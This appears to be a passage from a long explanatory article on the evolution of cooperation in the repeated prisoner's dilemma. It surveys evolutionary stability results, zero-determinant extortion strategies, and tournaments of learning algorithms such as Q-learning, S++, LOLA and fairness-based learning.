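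In *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007) modelled a finite population, with mistakes and mutation, containing four strategies: always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Selection favoured always defect when the benefit of cooperation was below a critical value, and win-stay, lose-shift when it was above. Selection never favoured tit for tat, but its presence lowered the benefit that win-stay, lose-shift needed. This fits the calculations above, in which tit for tat displaces defectors effectively but does poorly after its own mistakes.

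The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on both players moving at the same time. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, the strategy is evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game if mistakes are rare and b/c is large enough. When players take turns, every stable cooperative strategy with a one-round memory randomises after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable. As a result, evolved cooperation rates are often lower in the alternating game, though by less than this difference in stability might suggest.

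### How cooperation collapses and returns

Even without mistakes, a tit-for-tat population is not secure. As long as nobody defects, unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit-for-tat players, so selection favors neither. The cooperators' share can then rise or fall by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

Suppose drift has reduced tit for tat to a share y of the population, and the rest are unconditional cooperators. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a rare defector averages 3 against unconditional cooperators and 0.3 against tit for tat, while everyone else earns 2. Defectors start to spread once y falls below c/(wb), or about 37%.

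Defectors may still fail to take over, because they deplete the unconditional cooperators they exploit. Under replicator dynamics with these three strategies, whenever defectors are present, tit for tat's share rises if it is above c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)) and falls if it is below. This is the same invasion threshold as before, and it doesn't depend on how the other two strategies divide the rest of the population. So if tit for tat has between 5.6% and 37% of the population when defectors appear, defectors spread for a while and then die out. If it has less than 5.6%, cooperation collapses. At w = 0.5 the two limits are 50% and 67%, so cooperation can collapse after much less drift. In a small population, chance can also make a temporary rise in defection permanent.

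The return to cooperation also starts with drift. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors it behaves exactly like always defect, so it can become common by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can then establish cooperation with it. With the same numbers, this strategy averages 1.7 against suspicious tit for tat and −0.19 against always defect, so it spreads once suspicious tit for tat makes up about 10% of the population.

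In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen looked for such detours in long simulations. Each player was a finite-state machine, and mutations could add or delete a state, change its move or redirect a transition, so strategies could evolve to any level of complexity. The game was the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff, and w was 0.75. The populations started with only defectors and went back and forth between cooperation and defection. In populations of more than 500, over 80% of the departures from an equilibrium began with a neutral mutant that allowed another strategy to invade, and at 1,000 players all of them did.

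Short runs can hide such cycles. Kuan and Salecha (2020), in *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, evolved 20 machines at a time for 1,000 generations and concluded that the populations reached evolutionarily stable states. Cooperation emerged reliably when only the highest scorers survived, but it failed to dominate when survivors were chosen at random. Much longer runs are needed to support the claim of stability. García and van Veelen mention earlier simulations by Kristian Lindgren that ran for up to 90,000 generations and did show cycles.

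### What the instability theorems rule out

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that a suitable combination of mutants can undermine any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. For example, tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, does just as well as tit for tat in a population of cooperators. If a few suspicious tit-for-tat players, which defect first and then play tit for tat, also appear, tit for tat gets locked into alternating retaliation with them. Tit for two tats ignores their opening defection, and the two cooperate from the second round on. It therefore earns more than tit for tat and can spread.

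The argument works for other pure strategies because two copies playing each other follow a single course of play and never reach most possible situations. A mutant can behave differently in those situations without lowering its payoff. A second mutant can then create one of those situations and reward the first for behaving differently.

García and van Veelen proved a broader result. If the game is likely enough to continue, every Nash equilibrium can be destabilized by a neutral mutant followed by a second mutant with a real advantage. This holds for finite mixtures of strategies and for strategies of any complexity, so a longer memory or a cleverer program doesn't prevent this.

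Still, the theorem guarantees only that a path out exists, and a population may not find it soon. Infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable, meaning no rare mutant does better than they do, and a population can stay with one of them for a long time. The large populations García and van Veelen studied spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria. How much of that time is cooperative depends on which mutants appear and how often, and García and van Veelen argue that how populations explore strategies deserves more attention than how sophisticated the strategies are.

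The theorem also assumes that players never make mistakes. If every move can go wrong, every situation eventually arises, and a mutant that behaves differently in one of them is no longer neutral. Boyd later proved in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always defect meets this condition, and so does win-stay, lose-shift when cooperation is profitable enough and the game is long enough. Mistakes therefore don't favour cooperation as such, and they ruin tit for tat. Even an evolutionarily stable strategy can be displaced if a competing strategy becomes common enough by chance.

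### Zero-determinant strategies

The research so far had asked which strategies survive in populations. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, asked how much control one player can have over a match. They found memory-one strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does:

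απ_X + βπ_Y + γ = 0

Player X can enforce this relation by choosing three numbers α, β and γ and setting its four probabilities of cooperating to

- p_CC = 1 + αR + βR + γ
- p_CD = 1 + αS + βT + γ
- p_DC = αT + βS + γ
- p_DD = αP + βP + γ

provided that all four lie between 0 and 1. The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's proof, in which the determinant of a matrix becomes zero. Hilbe and colleagues give a simpler proof. After each outcome, the expression α × (X's payoff) + β × (Y's payoff) + γ equals the change in X's chance of cooperating from that round to the next. After mutual cooperation, for example, X has just cooperated and does so again with probability p_CC, a change of p_CC − 1. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because X's cooperation rate can't rise or fall forever. The average of the expression is therefore zero too, which is the relation above.

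The opponent can't escape by using a longer memory or changing strategy often. By choosing the right probabilities of cooperating, X can fix Y's average payoff at any level between P and R, but X can't fix its own.

| Type | Relation enforced by X | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | π_X − P = χ(π_Y − P), with χ > 1 | X gets the larger share of any gain over mutual defection |
| Tit for tat | π_X = π_Y | Both earn the same |
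| Generous | π_X − R = χ(π_Y − R), with χ > 1 | X bears the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation |

With Axelrod's payoffs, the strategy with cooperation probabilities p_CC = 11/13, p_CD = 1/2, p_DC = 7/26 and p_DD = 0 is extortionate with χ = 3. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round. It then scores 1.91 a round and the extortioner scores 3.73. Compared with the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the extortioner gains 2.73, three times the opponent's gain of 0.91. Press and Dyson also tested an extortioner with χ = 5 against an opponent that adjusted its strategy in small steps that raised its own payoff. In every run, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 a round while the extortioner scored 3.94.

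The "evolutionary opponent" in the title is one that adapts its strategy while the extortioner's stays fixed. An opponent that realises the extortioner might also change its strategy has a reason to hold out for a better split, as a person offered an unfair deal might.

### Why extortion loses in a population

An extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but selection depends on how its average payoff compares with everyone else's. The table gives long-run payoffs in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, without noise.

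| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Two such opponents earn together, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.40 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.92 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Tit for tat | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's gain, which is possible only if neither gains anything. The more extortioners there are, the more often they meet and earn nothing. They can exploit unconditional cooperators, but in this example the mixture settles at one third extortioners, and tit for tat can then invade. Win-stay, lose-shift loses every match against an extortioner, but its players do so well with one another that it still outcompetes extortioners in any population larger than 1 + χ, where χ is the multiple extortioners demand (here three, so the population must be larger than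 four).

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which mutants could have any memory-one strategy. Extortion did well only in very small populations (up to about ten players with their settings), where holding down a competitor's payoff is almost as good as raising one's own. In larger populations, extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. Extortioners do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can replace the defectors by drift, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extortioners.

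Extortion is more successful between two separate populations, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts evolved to extort and the symbionts evolved to cooperate, leaving the hosts with over 90% of the surplus. At equal speeds, neither side could extort the other. The slower population wins for the same reason that Press and Dyson's fixed strategy beats an adapting opponent.

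Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze reached a similar conclusion about single populations using Axelrod's payoffs. As *The Art of War* summarises their work, zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution but can be effective if players recognise their own kind. Such players can extort those using other strategies and cooperate with one another. The advantage lasts only until other strategies evolve ways to evade this recognition.

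Generous strategies do much better than extortionate ones. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) started populations of 100 at randomly chosen extortionate strategies. When mutants were limited to zero-determinant strategies, the populations evolved towards generosity. When mutants could have any memory-one strategy, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as expected by chance, except when they were very small.

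Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy "durable", or evolutionarily robust, if no mutant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral newcomer, whose chance is 1/N in a population of N. Their result holds under weak selection, against mutants with any length of memory. In a large population, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if its χ is between 1 and about 2, which means it bears more of any loss than its partner does, but no more than about twice as much. One example is a tit-for-tat player who forgives 2/11 of defections, which has a χ of 1.5 when b = 3 and c = 1. Against a permanent defector, it averages −0.18 and the defector averages 0.55. Mutual cooperation would give each player 2, so it loses 2.18 and the defector loses 1.45.

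In the same game, χ reaches 2 at a forgiveness rate of 2/7 (about 29%), well below the two thirds at which defection starts to break even in a single match. The most dangerous mutant defects against the residents but cooperates with its own kind. If the residents forgive more than 2/7 of defections, this mutant starts to outscore them before it makes up a third of the population, and it reaches that point by chance often enough to have better odds of taking over than a neutral mutant.

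Win-stay, lose-shift fails this robustness test, and Stewart and Plotkin constructed a strategy that selectively replaces it. Hilbe and colleagues, however, found populations dominated by strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift. The two findings are compatible because robustness concerns the worst possible mutant, while a simulation mostly produces ordinary ones. In Stewart and Plotkin's own simulations, populations also spent a lot of time near win-stay, lose-shift.

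How well generosity works depends on the setting. The University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness* describes a later study by the same two biologists, in which selfish strategies became more successful when the game's payoffs could vary as well as the strategies.

### Partners and rivals

Many of the strategies above fall into one of two classes. A **partner** earns R with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more than R against it. If an opponent earns R, the partner does too. A **rival** never earns less than its opponent. Generous tit for tat is a partner if it forgives rarely enough. Grim trigger is also a partner, and so is win-stay, lose-shift if 2R > T + P and the game is long enough. Always defect and the extortioners are rivals. Always cooperate is neither, because defectors earn T against it.

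A partner can lose a match badly, but it is protected because its opponent would have earned more by cooperating. A rival never lets itself fall behind, so it can never be the first to cooperate, and two rivals will defect throughout. As long as the match may end at any time, no strategy can be both, since a partner has to cooperate in the first round and a rival can't. Tit for tat is both only in an endless match, where a first-round loss doesn't affect its average payoff.

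Murase and Baek (2020) point out in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that partners do well in large populations and rivals do well in head-to-head matches. A player in a population of two needs only to outscore the other one, but in a population of a thousand it gains almost nothing by lowering a single opponent's score and a great deal by cooperating with the many others who use its strategy.

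With a longer memory, a player can have both advantages even when moves sometimes go wrong. Murase and Baek searched exhaustively through strategies that remember more than one round and found some, which they call "friendly rivals", that cooperate fully with their own kind and never let an opponent get ahead. No memory-one strategy combines these properties, so studies confined to memory-one strategies couldn't have found a friendly rival. One friendly rival, CAPRI, follows five rules: cooperate while both players cooperate, accept punishment after its own mistake, punish an opponent's defection, recover cooperation when the opponent offers it, and defect otherwise. It did very well in their evolutionary simulations under a wide range of conditions. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, then tested whether friendly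 rivals would evolve without being designed, and found that dividing the population into groups helps them evolve.

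## Competitions among learning algorithms

The entrants described so far kept the same program for a whole match, and only selection changed what a population played. A learning algorithm revises its strategy during the match, so its score depends on both how fast it learns and what it ends up playing.

### Learning against a moving target

A learner that faces a fixed strategy can try different moves and keep the ones that score well. If the partner is also learning, the results of these trials go out of date because the partner changes, partly in response to the trials. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, describe this as one of two basic difficulties for learners in repeated games. The other is the large number of equilibria described by the folk theorem. Permanent defection can be one of them, so two learners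 may converge on it.

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, shows how this happens. The learner keeps a score Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, where the situation might be the outcome of the last round. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the payoff the learner just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest score of any action available in the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the score, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count, like w in the earlier calculations. The learner usually takes the action with the highest score, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random.

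If two Q-learners with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 have been defecting for a long time under Axelrod's payoffs, each one's score for defecting is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A learner that tries cooperation alone gets 0 for that round, and if the next situation is also worth 10, the trial scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cooperating scores higher than defecting only if both try it in the same round, which gives 3 + 9 = 12. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, each learner cooperates by accident about once in 200 rounds, and both do so together about once in 40,000. Even then, with a learning rate of α = 0.1, the score for cooperating rises only from 9 to 9.3, still below 10. Learners that could cooperate profitably may therefore defect for thousands of rounds first, and they will be recorded as defectors in a short competition.

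### Learners against equilibrium players

Most early research on learning in games studied pairs of learners. *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games* (Airiau, Saha and Sen, 2007) instead studied an evolving population of learning and non-learning algorithms. The algorithms played all 57 structurally distinct games in which two players have two moves each, rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4, and disagree about which outcome is best. These games include the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does.

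Nine algorithms first met in a round robin, with 1,000 rounds of each game in each of the two roles.

| Entrant | How it chooses its move | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Best reply to how often the partner has made each move | 3.014 |
| Saby | Assumes that the partner reacts to Saby's own last move | 3.003 |
| Best reply | Best reply to the partner's last move | 2.951 |
| Best reply to fictitious play | Assumes that the partner uses fictitious play | 2.949 |
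| Bully | Fixed play that pushes learners towards moves that suit Bully | 2.939 |
| Nash | Always plays its part of a one-round Nash equilibrium | 2.906 |
| Maximin | Maximises its guaranteed payoff | 2.768 |
| Generalised tit for tat | Copies the partner's last move | 2.751 |
| Random | Picks a move at random | 2.388 |

Airiau and colleagues then simulated populations of 10,000 agents, using three procedures to update the agents' algorithms each generation. In the first, agents tended to adopt the algorithm of the higher scorer in a randomly drawn pair. In the second, the higher scorer's advantage grew with the gap in payoffs. In the third, agents copied algorithms in proportion to their scores. The procedures took about 300, 200 and more than 1,200 generations to settle, and all led to the same mixture of algorithms.

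The results depended on which algorithms were present. Starting from equal numbers of random, maximin, tit-for-tat and best-reply agents, best reply took over. When 1% of the population played Nash, Nash took over instead, mainly because Nash players do slightly better with each other than best-reply players do. But when 1% used fictitious play, Nash spread for a while and then died out, leaving 65.6% fictitious play and the rest best reply. With all nine algorithms present, Nash again rose and fell. The final population had about 58% best reply to fictitious play, 22% fictitious play and 20% Saby. Each of these three does well enough against the others to keep its share.

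Bully never lost a head-to-head comparison, but it does badly against copies of itself. It survived in a population that lacked best reply to fictitious play, where it could exploit Saby and best reply. It falls just short in the final mixture above, where the pairwise scores that Airiau and colleagues report imply that it would average 2.974 a round, against 2.979 for the three survivors and 2.925 for Nash.

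This tournament provides good evidence that learners displace players who always use a fixed equilibrium strategy, but much weaker evidence about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, fictitious play and the two best-reply algorithms defect in every round. Of the 42 games with a single equilibrium in pure strategies, there are only four in which both players could do better than the equilibrium. An algorithm could therefore win the tournament without solving a social dilemma.

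### Twenty-five algorithms, six measures

A much larger comparison followed a decade later. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested 25 algorithms on the 144 distinct two-player, two-move games, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked each algorithm on six measures:

- its average payoff in a round robin
- the share of partners against which it was the best choice
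- its worst relative score against any partner
- its share of the population over 10,000 generations of replicator dynamics
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two measures

The ranks of some well-known entrants show how much the length of the match matters.

| Algorithm | Round-robin rank (100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds) | Replicator rank (100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds) |
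|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Bully | 3 / 2 / 1 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Fictitious play | 2 / 8 / 14 | 3 / 12 / 15 |
| Q-learning | 17 / 17 / 7 | 19 / 18 / 7 |
| Generalised tit for tat | 11 / 14 / 22 | 8 / 8 / 22 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 / 17 / 24 | 12 / 20 / 24 |
| Exp3 (a regret minimiser) | 19 / 23 / 11 | 15 / 23 / 12 |

Q-learning rose ten or more places in the rankings between 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, while fictitious play fell. Only S++ stayed near the top, ranking first or second on every measure at every game length.

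Win-stay, lose-shift and tit for tat do well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across the full range of games, and they don't adapt to a particular partner. Under Axelrod's payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5 a round against a player that always defects, for as long as the match lasts. A learning algorithm would soon start defecting every round and earn 1. The longer the match, the further strategies with such failures fall behind algorithms that correct them.

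Regret minimisers fail for a different reason. Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round, against the same moves by the partner. Reducing regret works well in poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It can mislead in a repeated dilemma, because the partner would not have made the same moves if the player had chosen differently. A player who cooperates with tit for tat for 100 rounds earns 300 points. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, a regret of 200. But a player who defected throughout would have earned only 104, because tit for tat would have defected in every round after the first.

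### How S++ works

S++ is an "expert" algorithm, which means that it chooses among ready-made strategies instead of building one move by move. It goes through these steps:

1. Before play, it uses both players' payoffs to work out possible deals. Under Axelrod's payoffs, these include mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, and lopsided arrangements. For example, the players can alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which only the partner cooperates, which gives S++ an average of 4 and the partner 1.5. It selects five deals that range from fair to one-sided.
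2. It creates two experts for each deal. One simply plays its part. The other also punishes a partner who departs from the deal, until the partner would have been better off keeping to it. Three further experts include a simple reinforcement learner and a strategy that maximises its guaranteed payoff.
3. It sets an aspiration level, A, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable.
4. It estimates the highest payoff that each expert could bring and prunes those that fall short of A.
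5. It selects one of the remaining experts by a "satisficing" rule, which keeps an expert that is good enough and otherwise looks for another.
6. It follows that expert for m rounds, earning an average of R, and then updates its aspiration level to λᵐA + (1 − λᵐ)R, where λ is between 0 and 1. It then returns to step 4.

Suppose the aspiration level A starts at 4, with λ = 0.99 and m = 10, and the partner rejects every one-sided deal, so both players earn 1 a round. A drops to 3.7 after 10 rounds and to about 2.8 after 50. Once A is below 3, S++ no longer prunes the experts that offer mutual cooperation, because they can earn 3 a round. If the partner accepts, S++ earns more than A and stays with the deal. A then rises towards 3 but no higher, so S++ keeps cooperating.

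The same steps lead to different play with other partners. If the partner always cooperates, the reinforcement learner among the experts quickly learns to defect. If the partner always defects, the aspiration level falls until mutual defection is acceptable, which limits the losses.

S++ also bullies. When it plays Chicken against a copy of itself, it first tries to get the larger share and turns to fair deals only after this fails. Against a weaker reinforcement learner, this works, and S++ keeps taking the larger share. S, a simpler relative without the pruning step, did not bully the same learner consistently. Pruning removes the fair deals while the aspiration level is high, so the partner faces steady pressure until it gives in. Against Bully, S++ gives in because that is the best reply.

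Crandall and colleagues found that both the experts and the way of choosing among them contributed to these results. Exp3 had the same experts and still did poorly. However, unlike an ordinary Q-learner, S++ needs its partner's payoffs as input. Crandall had also developed S++ before this study, and he helped choose the opponents and measures used to test it. Crandall and colleagues later gave S++ the ability to exchange messages and tested this version, S#, with people.

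### When reward learners cooperate

Researchers have since studied more precisely when simple learners reach cooperation on their own. According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, two Q-learners cooperate at a high rate by learning win-stay, lose-shift if they retain past experience (low α) and give the future a lot of weight (high γ). If they retain experience but give the future little weight, cooperation persists at a lower level.

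In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived conditions for strategies to be stable among Q-learners that can see both players' last moves in a repeated donation game. Grim trigger can be a stable result of learning if γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift if γ > c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. When γ is large and exploration is rare, grim trigger becomes unstable but win-stay, lose-shift remains stable. In simulations, learners reliably reached win-stay, lose-shift, even from permanent defection. They could leave defection because each update used a limited sample of rounds, and chance variation in the samples sometimes pushed both learners towards cooperation.

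Tit for tat is not a stable result at any γ. A learner whose partner plays tit for tat does best by always cooperating if γ > c/b and by always defecting otherwise. It therefore gains nothing by keeping tit for tat's rule of retaliation.

Geng and colleagues also found a false kind of cooperation in one-round games, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. If learners start with optimistic estimates and explore too little, they can keep cooperating because their estimates for the two moves stay equal. With b = 3 and c = 1, this can happen whenever the exploration rate ε is below about 0.42, but more exploration removes it. A high cooperation rate in a simulation therefore doesn't show that the learners have a good reason to cooperate.

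Cooperation also depends on what learners observe. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a game for two million rounds with 2,500 Q-learners on a grid, where each learner could see only how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, the learners cooperated only when they explored at random, and with twelve, they kept switching moves without settling on a policy. In networks where some players had many more connections than others, the best-connected players almost never cooperated, the reverse of what happens when players imitate successful neighbours.

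Learners that differ from each other can succeed where identical ones fail. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners playing the donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2. Each learner had two probabilities of cooperating: p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. At every learning step, each learner changed its p and q in the direction that would most increase its own payoff against the current population.

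Whether a player gains by cooperating depends on the partner's reciprocity, r = p − q. If the player cooperates in a share x of rounds, the partner cooperates in a share q + rx. Each extra unit of cooperation therefore lowers the player's payoff by c and raises it by br, which is a net gain only if r is greater than c/b. Selfish learners become more cooperative when they mostly face partners above this threshold and less cooperative when they mostly face partners below it.

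When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied widely around the same average, it ended close to generous tit for tat. In both cases forgiveness collapsed first. Fast learners also lost their reciprocity, but some slow learners still readily reciprocated cooperation when almost nobody forgave defection. These slow learners made cooperation profitable again for the rest. Small random errors in learning had a similar effect in a population, though not in an isolated pair.

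Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit for tat, running 500 simulations for each condition. Populations with varied learning rates always returned to full reciprocity, and those with uniform rates never did. The rates stayed fixed during the simulations, so the model cannot show whether selection would preserve the variation that cooperation depends on.

### Selection on the learning rule

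Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let selection change a learning rule. Their learners repeatedly compare their current move with the alternative and switch according to the Fermi rule, in which the parameter β sets how sensitive they are to payoffs. Learning is noisier when β is low. Offspring inherit β with small mutations, and learners with higher average payoffs have more offspring.

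In most prisoner's dilemmas β rises without limit, because the more sensitive learner defects more often and earns more than its partner. Selection for better learning therefore reduces cooperation and lowers the population's average payoff. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, two learners with β = 2 cooperate about 27% of the time, and two with β = 5 only 8%.

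Other games can favour noisy learners. In the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Chicken, a noisy learner often abandons the equilibrium that gives it the lower payoff, because it loses little by leaving. A more sensitive partner then gives way, which moves both players to the equilibrium that is better for the noisy learner. In one example, β stopped rising at 5.58. In some stag hunts, where cooperating is best only if the partner cooperates too, the population split into noisy and sensitive learners, and average payoffs rose.

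These learners choose only between cooperating and defecting, so they cannot reciprocate. When Couto and colleagues instead let them choose between tit for tat and always defecting, β could rise indefinitely, stop at a finite value or split, depending on how much the future counted. So the bleak result for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily apply to learners that can respond to a partner's earlier moves.

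### Learners that shape their partners

The learners above treat their partners as part of the environment. An opponent-shaping learner also accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced this idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* with a rule called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for their long-run payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA looks one learning step ahead and tries to raise

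V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take to increase V₂. The last term is what the partner's next step is worth to player 1. Player 1 can influence this step, because what the partner learns depends on the strategy it faces. If θ₁ rewards cooperation, for example, a selfish partner will learn to cooperate more.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection, and pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit for tat. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a round-robin tournament against other learning algorithms. Foerster and colleagues write that its cooperation arises "out of self-interest".

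It was not obvious why two LOLA learners should cooperate. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes a naive partner, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA, and notes that this can produce "arrogant" behaviour, in which each learner acts as though it could shape the other without adapting itself.

Meulemans and colleagues found an explanation for cooperation between learners by training "learning-aware" players, which see many matches in a row and can therefore observe how a partner learns. Against naive learners, these players learned to extort, much like the strategies of Press and Dyson. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pressured the other into learning to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

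Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware players, even when all of them started from permanent defection. Groups with only learning-aware players kept defecting. Naive learners gave learning-aware players a reason to stop defecting, because a player can profit by teaching naive learners to cooperate. Encounters between learning-aware players turned extortion into cooperation. LOLA combines these two influences when it looks only a few steps ahead, but when it looked many steps ahead, both players tried to extort and earned little.

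Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained the same result without a separate class of naive learners. Their players were sequence models, neural networks that use the whole match history to choose the next move. Half of their 100-round matches were against another learning player and half against a randomly chosen memory-one strategy, and they were not told which kind of partner they had. The players learned to work out a partner's strategy during the match and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion, as naive learners are, and mutual extortion again turned into cooperation. When Weis and colleagues told the players who their partner was, or removed the memory-one opponents, training led to mutual defection.

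The most recent of these competitions tested a shaping rule found by computer search. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network called DUOS to update a player's strategy after each 20-round match, based on that player's own experience. Unlike LOLA, it needs no access to the partner's strategy or payoffs. They entered it in round robins against LOLA, other shaping methods and a naive learner. DUOS had the best average score across the five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it lost six of its eight head-to-head matches but came first on total points, as tit for tat did in Axelrod's tournaments.

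DUOS cooperated far less with the naive learner than with a copy of itself. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. When Lee and colleagues replayed the naive learner's matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. It had evidently learned to cooperate in response to the way DUOS changed its play over time.

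The result with copies should be discounted somewhat, because when DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs. A change in strategy therefore gained credit only if it raised the pair's total, which breaks the condition that only an entrant's own payoff should count. The competition also had no reproduction. In an evolving population, DUOS would gradually run out of naive learners to exploit, and its score would depend increasingly on play with copies, where most of the other shaping methods did much worse.

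### Regard for others or good prediction

Most of this cooperation involves no regard for the partner. Neither Q-learners nor Wolfe and Plotkin's learners include the partner's payoff in their calculations. Prediction is enough to explain their behavior, and poor prediction causes the false cooperation in one-round games.

S++ and LOLA use the partner's payoffs to influence the partner. S++ needs them to design offers and punishments, and LOLA needs them to forecast what the partner will learn. An algorithm's behaviour towards weak partners is better evidence of how much regard it has for others. DUOS defected in five rounds out of six against the naive learner, which nearly always cooperated, and a player with much regard for others would have little reason to do that. Similarly, S++ offers fair deals after its attempts to get more have failed.

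Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that also works with more than two players, is a harder case. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula. The learner judges a move by its own advantage (how much better the move is than its usual play) plus the partner's advantage multiplied by a running total of the learner's own past advantages. The partner's interests therefore directly affect the choice of move, but the multiplier can be negative, so the learner favours moves that help the partner after a good run and moves that hurt the partner after a bad one. This builds reciprocity into the learning rule, which its designers derived from the aim of influencing other players. In the fairness-based learning rule of McAvoy and colleagues, by contrast, the partner's payoff is part of what the learner tries to improve.

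## Selfish learning against learning that values fairness

A learner that tries to raise its partner's payoff risks being exploited, since a selfish partner can accept the help and give nothing back. McAvoy and colleagues tested whether such a learner can survive when selection depends only on its own payoff. They ran an evolutionary competition between selfish learning and a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), which aims for a high total payoff and an even split. FMTL displaced selfish learning in most of the games they tried, provided players had enough time to learn before selection acted on their learning rules.

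### Two rules and their objectives

Both rules use the local search described earlier, in which a player switches to a nearby candidate strategy only if it does better against the partner's current one. Here a candidate can differ from the current strategy in several probabilities at once. The rules differ in what counts as better. If π_X is the learner's own payoff and π_Y the partner's, the possible objectives are:

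- selfishness: V_S = π_X
- efficiency: V_E = π_X + π_Y
- fairness: V_F = −|π_X − π_Y|

A selfish learner always tries to increase V_S. An FMTL learner works on efficiency with probability ω and on fairness with probability 1 − ω, where

ω = exp(−(π_X − π_Y)² / (2σ²))

The parameter σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, and in the donation game it was 0.1. When both players earn the same, ω is 1 and the learner considers only the total payoff. ω falls to 0.61 at a payoff gap of 0.1 and to 0.01 at a gap of 0.3, where the learner almost always tries to narrow the gap, whichever player is ahead.

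FMTL never optimizes its own payoff alone. When it is optimizing efficiency, it accepts a lower payoff if the total rises. When it is optimizing fairness and earning less than its partner, it accepts a lower payoff if the partner's falls by more. Its help therefore counts as proximate prosocial behaviour, even though its survival depends only on its own payoff.

### How one FMTL learner ends mutual defection

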